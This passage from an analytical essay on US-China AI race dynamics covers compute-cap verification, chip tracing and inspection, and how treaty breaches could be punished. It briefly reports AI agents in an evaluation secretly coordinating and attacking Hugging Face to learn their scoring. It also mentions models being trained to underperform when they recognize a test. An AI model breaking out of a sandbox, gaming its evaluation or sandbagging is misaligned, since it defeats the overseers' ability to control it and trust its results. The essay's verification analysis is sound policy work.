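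Taken at face value, the two leaders' statements suggest that Xi puts x higher than Trump does. But China is behind and would gain from American restraint even if Xi thought the race was safe. Trump leads the country that is ahead, so he has a reason to play down dangers that others cite in favor of slowing it. His public position may also differ from his government's private one. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments were discussing safeguards while Trump publicly rejected them. Racing also doesn't show that a government is unafraid, because a frightened government that distrusts its rival will race too.

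Events in 2026 gave both leaders more reason to worry. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. The attack showed that a leading developer could lose control of hundreds of agents at once, though it was far from a catastrophe.

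Public alarm grew in September. ABC News reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic over what he considered reckless risks, and that a senior safety researcher there saw a 10 percent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also cut back development. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. By mid-September these fears had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

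The companies' slowdowns are better evidence of real fear than speeches, because slowing down costs money. Yet Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observed that each country sees the other as the problem. An accident that each government blames on the other's recklessness could raise x while lowering trust.

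Surveys show that many experts take the danger seriously. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. They also cite a 2025 poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

From this and from government action since 2023, they infer that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. The trend has been less steady than they suggest. Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. And the surveys covered researchers and the American public, not the officials in Washington and Beijing who would have to agree to stop. x is plausibly above 2 for many researchers and some company leaders, but it is unclear whether it is for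 Trump or Xi.

### Companies race too

Neither country acts as a single player. Roussel and colleagues concede that American presidents face an election every four years and may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interests. Companies also compete inside each country. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which participants acted out the development of advanced AI. In most of them, states raced through their companies, and the race led companies to neglect safety.

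Some company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two firms that each suspect the other might never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. In their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. They always race when the danger is low, and may either race or hold back when it is moderate. When the danger is high enough,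 it is no longer stable for both to race, partly because a firm that pauses can count on its rival's fear of disaster.

Both papers suggest that their results may apply to the United States and China. For companies, the results may be too pessimistic, because a government can order all the companies in its country to stop, so they don't have to trust each other. The results may also be too hopeful, because a disaster costs the firms in these models only their future profits, while the rest of the world could lose far more. A firm's x may therefore be too low for it to stop even when its country's x is high enough.

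An agreement between the two governments also depends on whether each can control its own developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose China promises to stop and must hold ten companies to that promise, each with an independent 90 percent chance of complying. The chance that all ten comply is about 35 percent, which is high enough for the United States to stop if x is 5, but not if x is 3.

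## Whether compliance with an AI agreement can be checked

If American inspectors could check each of those ten companies, Washington would not have to guess how many were keeping China's promise. Their findings would depend on the kind of promise China had made and how much it let them inspect.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "distinguishability" for how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how engineers develop it, where its owners deploy it and how fast they can convert it to military use. In the 1970s American and Soviet missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges, while civilian space rockets stood above ground at launch centers that looked very different. All four factors make military AI hard to tell from civilian AI. The same chips in the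 same building can train a model for a bank or an air force by much the same methods, and converting a civilian model to military use may take only some extra training.

Inspectors looking for violations also learn other things about a country, and what they learn depends on the technology's integration, meaning how widely the country uses it. In a nuclear plant, they learn about the nuclear program and little more. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets from such plants, but also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Inspectors who read an AI developer's code might learn about products across the economy and about weapons that use the same model.

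A ban on anti-satellite weapons is hard to verify because a spacecraft that can clear debris can also disable a satellite. Only close inspection would tell a peaceful spacecraft from a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban, and that the information inspectors would gain could create "an unacceptable risk". Later talks also failed, and Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to fail too.

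Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of the AI developer Anthropic make a similar point in a June 2026 essay. In excerpts published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (龙, *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*), they warn that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues while others pause may take the lead.

These objections apply most strongly to a ban on military AI alone. Inspectors enforcing a cap on all large training runs would not need to know what a model was for, though the cap would also apply to civilian developers. They could also look for chips instead of reading code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focus on chips because electricity has too many other uses, while algorithms and data take up hardly any space.

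In this respect, advanced chips are more like nuclear material, which states already let inspectors monitor, than like software. The comparison weakens as more of the economy depends on AI chips, because each data center then holds more of other people's secrets.

### What a large training run requires

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An advanced chip might deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a run of that size takes

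10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

A developer that wants to finish in 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. Each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so together they use about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 33,000 American homes.

Under the system that Baker and colleagues describe, each developer would confidentially declare its large clusters of chips and what it had used them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

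1. The developer really did the work it declared.
2. That work was within the rules.
3. The developer did not also use the declared chips for something else.
4. It has no other large collection of chips.

A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these is hardest to check. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations of the first three kinds but only 30 percent of secret clusters, they would have about a 30 percent chance of catching such a government.

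### Finding the chips

Inspectors could trace advanced chips from the factory to the scrapyard and ask to see a random sample to confirm that each chip was where its owner said. The sample could be small. If a country owned 4 million chips and had moved 29,000 of them to a secret site, a random sample of a little over 400 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

Tracing reveals where a country keeps its computing power, and an enemy could use that to choose targets. Baker and colleagues think governments could accept this, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

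No international system for tracing chips exists, and a late start would make one less reliable. By one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023. Checking a sample of listed chips can reveal that some are missing, but not that an owner left others off the list. Inspectors would also need access to the factories that supply Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

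Satellites can already find large data centers by their cooling equipment, power connections and construction work, and electricity records can help confirm how much power a site uses. A government can do much of this without its rival's permission, and these checks expose little that spies don't already collect. But an image of a building doesn't show which chips are inside or what they are computing. A developer could also hide a 40-megawatt cluster inside an industrial plant, or divide it among ten sites of 4 megawatts each. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks. The images are most useful for detecting the largest AI sites, which use hundreds of megawatts.

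### Looking inside the data center

Inspectors could visit data centers to count chips, check seals and cameras for tampering, and compare their findings with the owner's declaration. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades, with escorts from the host country. The United States and China have no such arrangement for inspecting each other's AI data centers, where inspectors might learn about customers, equipment and unreleased models.

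The closest existing equivalent to inspection under an AI agreement is the access that some AI companies give to outside evaluators. Even there, between parties on good terms, the material is sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

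Governments might build on this practice by letting inspectors see a great deal but report only a verdict. That works if both governments trust the inspectors. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an American organization's verdict on evidence they couldn't see themselves.

**Inspectors could check a developer's records by repeating parts of the training.** Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. With these copies, the code and the data, inspectors could repeat segments chosen at random. If a repeated segment doesn't produce roughly the next saved copy, the developer's account is false. This would expose a developer that declared a small, permitted run while using its chips for a forbidden one.

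Re-running declared jobs can't reveal work that a developer didn't declare. To find such work, inspectors would use the chips' power consumption to estimate how much computing they had done, then check whether the declared jobs accounted for it. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might invent records of training that never took place, and they list better tests for such fakes among the open research problems.

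The secrets at risk are the most valuable an AI company has, because anyone who copies a trained model can use it without paying to train it. One proposed safeguard is a small computing center that both sides guard. The inspecting country would supply the machines and protect them from tampering, while the inspected country would control the building and everything that left it. The center might release only the word "pass" or "fail". Nobody has yet built such a center for an AI agreement.

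A chip can be designed to start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a record of every job the chip runs. These records would give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips had done. Related features could run a test on a secret model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced versions of these features, and the British government's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot project with Anthropic.

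The chips' security probably would not withstand a hostile government, which could take the chips apart in its own laboratories. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. China would also have to trust that American chips contained no hidden functions, and the United States would have to trust that China had not altered them. Flaws in the hardware are usually impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

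**Devices beside chips.** Devices separate from the chips could copy a sample of the data passing between them, or measure their power use and temperature. The two governments could design these devices for security instead of speed and add some versions to existing data centers. A device that copies data would be well suited to espionage, so Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs, with each side able to scan and take apart devices chosen at random. Power meters reveal much less, which also makes them easier to fool.

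These devices need much more work. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* left for future research the question of how an adversary might defeat a verification system. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still expected that, without substantial progress, a determined state could get around the technical checks. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, report that the available methods vary in maturity and need further testing.

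Interest in doing that work is at least growing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a large report from Oxford, had contributors from a center for nuclear nonproliferation and from AI research groups such as MIRI. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*.

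### What people know

The oldest checks rely on people. A large training project needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report a violation to inspectors. An agreement could protect and reward those who do so privately, and inspectors could interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Intelligence agencies would continue to recruit sources and intercept messages. In principle, these methods can uncover any kind of cheating, including a secret site that no chip register lists.

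Governments could start using interviews with employees to check compliance almost at once, since interviews need no new technology. But whether interviews reveal a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal or frightened those people are. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons program stayed secret for 17 years despite its enormous staff. Interviews can also expose trade secrets unless both sides restrict the questions, and a government may punish an employee it suspects of talking.

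Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If three methods each have a 25 percent chance of catching a violation in a given period, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58 percent, slightly more than the 56 percent needed against the faster breakout in the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model. But if one trick defeats all three methods, combining them doesn't help. A secret cluster run by a small and loyal team, for instance, might escape both the chip register and the whistleblowers.

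### How better algorithms shrink the target

The run of 10²⁶ operations won't stay so large. As developers find better algorithms, they need less computing to reach the same result. Counting only this effect, and assuming no better chips, the number needed for a 100-day run falls as follows:

| Estimate of progress | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years | Time until the run needs a tenth as many |
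|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles every 16 months | 29,000 | 17,200 | 10,200 | 53 months |
| Efficiency triples every year | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 25 months |
| Efficiency rises sixfold every year | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 | 15 months |

The slowest rate comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years. Scher and colleagues cite the threefold rate in their draft agreement, and the sixfold rate is the later estimate by Ho and colleagues.

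At the sixfold rate, the run draws only about 1.1 megawatts after two years, which makes it much harder to detect by its power use. Tracing chips also becomes harder, because inspectors would have to check about 15,000 chips instead of 400 to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 800 out of 4 million were missing. The cluster would also fall outside Baker and colleagues' system, which they designed for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

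These figures may exaggerate how fast the smallest runs become dangerous. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but raises the efficiency of a run of 10²⁰ by only a tenth. A developer who shrinks a large run to fit a small cluster may therefore not get the full sixfold gain. But chips also improve, and a cheater can wait longer. With 400 chips instead of 800, the run would take 200 days.

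Developers have already trained frontier models with less computation than the cap in the example. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Even with perfect inspections, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would not have restricted most of those models.

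backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. The post notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, so a hidden second stage doesn't explain it. Another user replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. That may be true, but a limit that catches only the very strongest models leaves a lot of dangerous work outside it.

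### Lower limits, fewer chips or tests of ability

The simplest response is to lower the limit. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended since June that governments regulate large developers' models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this might cover more of Anthropic's models than its competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

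At the sixfold rate, lowering the limit from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ would help for about 15 months, after which a run just under the new limit could achieve what 10²⁶ operations had achieved at the start. Each further tenfold cut adds about another 15 months and requires inspectors to watch many more developers, including universities and ordinary businesses. A domestic regulator can ask companies to report their training runs and punish those that lie, but inspectors from a rival country would need their own way to find a run of 10²⁵ operations, which takes only about 2,900 of the chips in the example.

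A treaty could instead control chips in total. The draft by Scher and colleagues does this, requiring monitoring above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would take almost five years to complete the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft's ban begins, so small owners would pose little danger at first. The rule also covers clusters of 800 chips. But it requires governments to find and register almost every serious AI computer in the world, and it exposes far more civilian activity than checking only the largest sites would.

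Baker and colleagues think controlling compute probably cannot keep a given level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely, because chips will become more plentiful and algorithms more efficient. They would use verification to watch the most advanced projects, so that governments could understand new dangers and prepare defenses before the same abilities became cheap. Limits on making chips, or on expensive experiments with new algorithms, could give governments more time, but at a considerable cost.

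Companies could also limit the share of their chips that goes to making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing jobs and publish how much computing goes to each purpose. In one example, the share spent on research into new capabilities falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen say the basic version couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that error applied to a company with 480,000 chips, the company could still hide 28,800 of them, almost exactly enough for the original run.

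**Tests of ability.** Governments fear what a model can do, and the number of operations used to train it is only a rough guide to that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to define a safe model directly. A better rule might require developers to stop once tests showed that a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

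OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits that depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A model could therefore become much more capable with no change in its pretraining loss.

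Developers can also cheat on tests by handing over a weak model and keeping a strong one, or by training a model to do badly when it recognizes a test. Counting chips can give warning before a model is built, whereas tests of a finished model come afterward. An agreement might sensibly use compute to decide which projects inspectors examine and tests to decide what happens to those projects, but it would then need to protect both the hardware checks and the tests from cheating.

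### Promises that rivals can check now

At the end of 2026, the easiest promises to check were those a rival could see being kept. Each government can tell whether the other answers a hotline, attends a meeting or sends a promised notice, and can watch for very large new data centers by satellite. If both promise to keep certain dangerous abilities out of the models their companies release, each can test the other's public models. Testers can look especially closely at Chinese models that anyone can download, but tests of public models reveal nothing about unreleased systems.

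A limit on large training runs at declared sites is harder to check, but the two countries could begin with chip counts, visits and protections for whistleblowers while engineers worked on the devices. These checks would probably catch careless violations and might deter some deliberate ones, but neither government could yet be confident of catching a rival determined to hide a few thousand chips. A ban on research into better algorithms is even harder to check, because a small team can do some of that work with little equipment and memorize the results.

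Human control of military AI is among the hardest promises to check. Trump and Xi agreed on it in general terms in November 2026, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Monitoring compute is little help here. Baker and colleagues point out that small AI systems may be good enough for narrow military tasks, and such systems would fall below any compute threshold meant for the largest models. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can also look the same as one that doesn't, because the difference may be a single setting that operators could change minutes after inspectors left.

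Inspectors checking whether an officer must approve every strike would need access to command systems and weapons software, which are among a country's most closely guarded secrets. What they learned could help their own armed forces disable or deceive the weapons. A government could demonstrate a procedure in which an officer approves every strike, but it couldn't easily prove that it had no other procedure for wartime.

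Even with honest access, inspectors might not be able to tell whether a human controls a weapon. An officer who has five seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is formally in control, but may do nothing except agree. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as human control. Inspectors would then need to know what information the officer had, how much time there was and how often officers refused.

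Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when rivals can't check what the other possesses, they might limit behavior instead. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which an enemy could observe, but not their production. A promise not to use AI against nuclear command systems or civilian power grids would work the same way. The victim might notice a violation, though only after the damage had begun. If the promise is to keep weapons under human control, even the victim may not be able to tell whether it was broken, because a missile launched by a machine leaves the same crater as one launched by a person.

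## Whether a broken agreement can be punished in time

Detecting a violation achieves little if the violator keeps what it gained. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. A year later, he published an article asking "after detection—what?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) calls this the fundamental question about compliance with arms control. When no court can compel two great powers, the main consequence of cheating is that the other side stops restraining itself.

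### How long a cheat can go unanswered

Without the loss from accidents, the earlier payoffs are 3 for each side if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and 5 for a side that races alone. If two governments face this choice every quarter instead of once, each can hold back as long as the other does and race permanently once it discovers a violation.

Suppose the victim responds after L quarters. The cheat then gets 5 in each of those quarters and 1 in every later one, instead of 3 throughout. If d is the discount factor, honesty is worth 3/(1 − d) and cheating is worth

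[5 × (1 − dᴸ) + dᴸ]/(1 − d).

Honesty is worth at least as much when

dᴸ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At a discount factor of 0.9 a quarter, dᴸ is 0.53 after six quarters and 0.48 after seven. A response within six quarters is therefore enough to deter cheating, and seven is too late. Honesty is worth 30 in this example, which compares with cheating as follows:

| Quarters before the victim responds | Value of cheating if the race never ends | Shortest race that would still deter cheating |
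|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 2 quarters |
| 2 | 17.6 | 3 quarters |
| 4 | 23.8 | 8 quarters |
| 6 | 28.7 | 21 quarters |
| 7 | 30.9 | None |

The last column matters because a threat to race forever is hard to believe. A state whose rival is racing does better to race too, so the threat to start racing is credible. But once both are racing, each would gain by restoring the agreement and returning to a payoff of 3, so a state that cheats may expect to be forgiven. A threat to race for two or three quarters is easier to believe, but it deters cheating only if the victim responds quickly.

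Responding also takes time after inspectors find something. Officials have to weigh the evidence, leaders have to decide what to do, and engineers have to restart work they had stopped. American satellites spotted the Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar six years before the Soviets admitted it was illegal.

The limit of six quarters depends on how patient leaders are. It assumes a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, which means leaders value a payoff a year away at about two-thirds of the same payoff today. With a factor of 0.95 the limit would be thirteen quarters, and with 0.8 it would be three.

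### When a cheat could win outright

Patience doesn't help sustain an agreement if a government can cheat and gain a lasting, decisive lead before anyone finds out. The cheating government would then get 5 in every later round instead of the 3 it would get from cooperation, so cheating is better at any discount factor. A patient government is even more tempted to cheat, because it cares more about a permanent lead.

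In practice, a government could only guess whether cheating would bring such a lead. If b is the chance that it would do so before the victim responds, the condition for honesty becomes

(1 − b) × dᴸ ≥ 1/2.

If the response comes after four quarters, the deal fails when b exceeds about 24 percent. With perfect patience, it fails when b exceeds 50 percent.

The argument that AI allows this kind of breakout starts with AI systems that do AI research. If these systems could produce superintelligence within months, the short end of Hendrycks and Khoja's range, a power that cheated could finish well within six quarters. A 100-day training run takes little more than one quarter. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the same chips would achieve about 15 times as much after six quarters. Better algorithms are also easier to hide than chips.

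There are also good reasons to doubt it. If Davidson is right that many improvements mainly help large training runs, a hidden cluster would benefit less than the average figures suggest. A country that cheated would also have to turn its better model into a military advantage. Mueller expected that to take years, and Fearon doubts the advantage would be enough to disarm a nuclear power. During that time the country would have to keep its best system secret, even though using it widely would be the surest way to benefit from it.

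A secret project could plausibly produce a much better model within six quarters. It seems much less likely to gain permanent dominance over a nuclear-armed rival in that time, but nobody has seen fully automated AI research, so forecasts of its speed rest on little evidence. The prospect of breakout can ruin a deal even if leaders think it unlikely, and in the example a one-in-four chance would be enough.

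The two countries face different risks from cheating. If both halted now and China cheated, it would probably spend its first months catching up with existing American systems, whereas the United States, if it cheated, would extend its lead from the first day. China therefore needs quick detection more than the United States does, but it has less computing power with which to respond.

### What the victim can do

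Ikle considered four consequences of a detected violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and steps that go further. Resuming the race, which is a form of restoration, lowers the cheat's payoff to 1 in each later quarter but doesn't take back what the cheat has already gained. If sanctions reduced that payoff by a further 1 each quarter, the victim would have eight quarters to respond instead of six.

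If one country breaks the agreement, the most credible penalty is for the other to do the same, because it would want to anyway. It can only do so if it still has the chips and researchers. If the agreement had made both countries dismantle their laboratories, the honest country would be slow to respond. Keeping the laboratories ready to resume work would shorten the delay but also make cheating easier.

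A victim that withdraws from an agreement is freed from its limits but usually loses the right to inspect the other side. A long notice period would also make withdrawal too slow. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, or eight quarters, which is too long in the example. An AI treaty would need to let a victim suspend its obligations soon after a serious violation. Sabotage of the kind threatened under MAIM could work faster, but it would risk a wider conflict.

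Allies can make sanctions much harder to escape. The Netherlands and Japan supply equipment to Chinese chipmakers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a Senate proposal to compel both countries to match American restrictions. *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026) recommends joint economic deterrence by the United States and its allies.

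But joint sanctions require willing allies, and the threat is weaker if those allies are protecting themselves from the country that proposes it. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* concludes that Washington has stopped leading efforts to organize allies against China. At Davos in January 2026, Senator Christopher Coons said that Asian governments had been trying to align more closely with the United States when it imposed tariffs of 30 to 50 percent on them, according to Geopolitechs' transcript.

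### Chips, rare earths and mutual deterrence

Each country also controls supplies that the other needs. While the United States and its allies dominate advanced chips, China refines about 85 percent of the world's rare earths and makes about 90 percent of the permanent magnets that use them, according to RUSI's *Xi-Trump Pause on Rare-Earths Tariff Shields AI Bubble Temporarily*. These metals go into phones, guided missiles and AI hardware.

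Both governments used this leverage in 2025. When Trump raised tariffs in April, China answered within days with its own tariffs and export controls on several rare earths. American tariffs on China eventually reached 145 percent. In October Beijing greatly widened the controls, and Trump said he saw no reason to go ahead with a planned meeting with Xi. They met anyway on October 30 in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce. The truce extended a pause in tariffs and suspended China's wider rare-earth controls, according to Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*.

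Allison regards this as a form of "mutual deterrence". He told Caixin that Trump tried to bully Xi and found that Xi could threaten the entire American economy. Each side now knows that the other can do it serious harm, which Allison thinks makes the relationship more stable. He doesn't consider this desirable, because it depends on two countries threatening to do something terrible to each other. Sun (2026), in *China–US Relations After Trump’s Beijing Visit*, makes a similar argument and calls the condition "Mutually Assured Economic Destruction".

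The truce has modestly tested this idea. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced its extension from November 10 to January 10, 2027. He said that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but falling short on other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Washington therefore tolerated a partial breach to preserve the larger bargain. In November both governments prolonged the suspension of a set of measures, including Chinese port fees and an American plan to extend export controls to companies affiliated with blacklisted firms, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

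A harder test came a week later, on November 16, when the United States required overseas data centers that serve companies in China to identify their users, and required more licenses for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The aim was to stop Chinese developers from renting American chips they can't buy. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials prepared for retaliation. Eight days after the rule, China instead extended the suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China kept its separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users.

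The truce is encouraging evidence that quick, painful and visible retaliation can bring two great powers back to an agreement. But tariffs and export bans are public, so neither side had to find a hidden violation, and neither had to worry about permanent defeat.

Mutual deterrence can also protect a country that cheats. Washington might overlook a Chinese violation if punishing it would bring a rare-earth embargo, and Beijing might overlook an American one for fear of losing chips. American enforcement already shows signs of this. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, had broken export controls. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict the sales. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may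 have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News.

The United States also can't threaten to withhold its most advanced AI chips from China, because it already refuses to sell them. Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the Davos panel that the chip controls had pushed Chinese companies to train AI more efficiently. She imagined Washington one day wanting China to buy chips, as it now wants China to buy soybeans.

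Both kinds of leverage will probably weaken as each country looks for other suppliers. Asia Society notes that Chinese companies still need some advanced American chips but that Beijing is working to replace them. In Seth (2026), *Can the US and its allies break China’s grip on rare earths*, a senior American official calls for a strategy covering the whole supply chain to reduce dependence on China. Finding other suppliers makes sense for each country separately, but it would leave both with less to lose from breaking an agreement.

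### China's draft controls on AI exports

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls that would give it leverage more directly tied to AI. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

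AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that China's draft export controls cover installing restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already released openly or described in academic papers. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while public consultation ran until November 15. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own. It also called the revision routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

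The controls would punish the United States much less than a rare-earth embargo would, because American developers lead the field and can keep using Chinese models that are already public. They may matter more inside China. Licensing transfers of AI technology would help the government learn what its companies have and give it a way to discipline them, which it would need to keep a promise to Washington. But if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, American testers would lose one of the few easy ways to see what those models can do.

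### Designing an agreement that can survive a breach

Negotiators can make cheating less tempting by starting with small steps that either side can reverse, such as limiting only the largest training runs. Small steps limit what the victim loses before it responds, and a small violation is less likely to give the cheater a decisive lead. Starting small doesn't lengthen the six quarters in the example, because smaller stakes reduce the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment by the same proportion.

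The Busan truce is a useful model of a reversible step. Each government suspended measures without repealing them, so the measures return when the suspension ends unless both agree to renew it. A leader who would rather avoid a quarrel therefore does not have to make a new decision to punish the other side. This works well for tariffs and chip sales, which everyone can see.

An expiry date is riskier for a limit that a government could break in secret. A government that can hide its cheating until the deal ends escapes punishment, so each side has a reason to start cheating shortly before the end. Each can expect the other to do this, and so start even earlier. A fixed review date avoids the problem if the limit stays in force until both governments agree to change it. For AI, they would need to meet at least once a year, because at the sixfold rate a training run needs only a tenth as much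 computing after 15 months.

They could also agree in advance on how to respond to ambiguous evidence. Suppose inspectors have a 2 percent chance each quarter of wrongly reporting a violation. If every report led to a permanent race, the agreement would have about one chance in three of collapsing within five years even if nobody cheated. A better procedure might start with a demand for an explanation within days, followed by an extra inspection and then a limited suspension of the victim's restraint. The suspension would have to be long enough to deter cheating, which in the example means three quarters of racing for a violation that lasted two.

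Officials who already talk regularly could handle the early stages better. Allison told Caixin that the United States and China need continuous, private conversations below the level of their leaders. He contrasted House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which led to a year of very bad relations, with a transit by Taiwan's leader, Lai Ching-te, that the two governments discussed beforehand.

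Shared gains give both sides more to lose. If cooperation brought each country an extra benefit worth 1 a quarter, and a cheat kept receiving it until the victim responded, the limit would rise from six quarters to eight. Sanctions that reduced the cheat's payoff by 1 would raise the limit just as much, but shared gains also make both countries better off while they keep the agreement. The benefit might be access to chips, joint medical research or lower tariffs. The 2026 summits produced a framework for tariff reductions worth $30 billion, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). But the framework belongs to the trade talks, and neither country would automatically lose the reductions by breaking a promise about AI.

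### When a later government drops the deal

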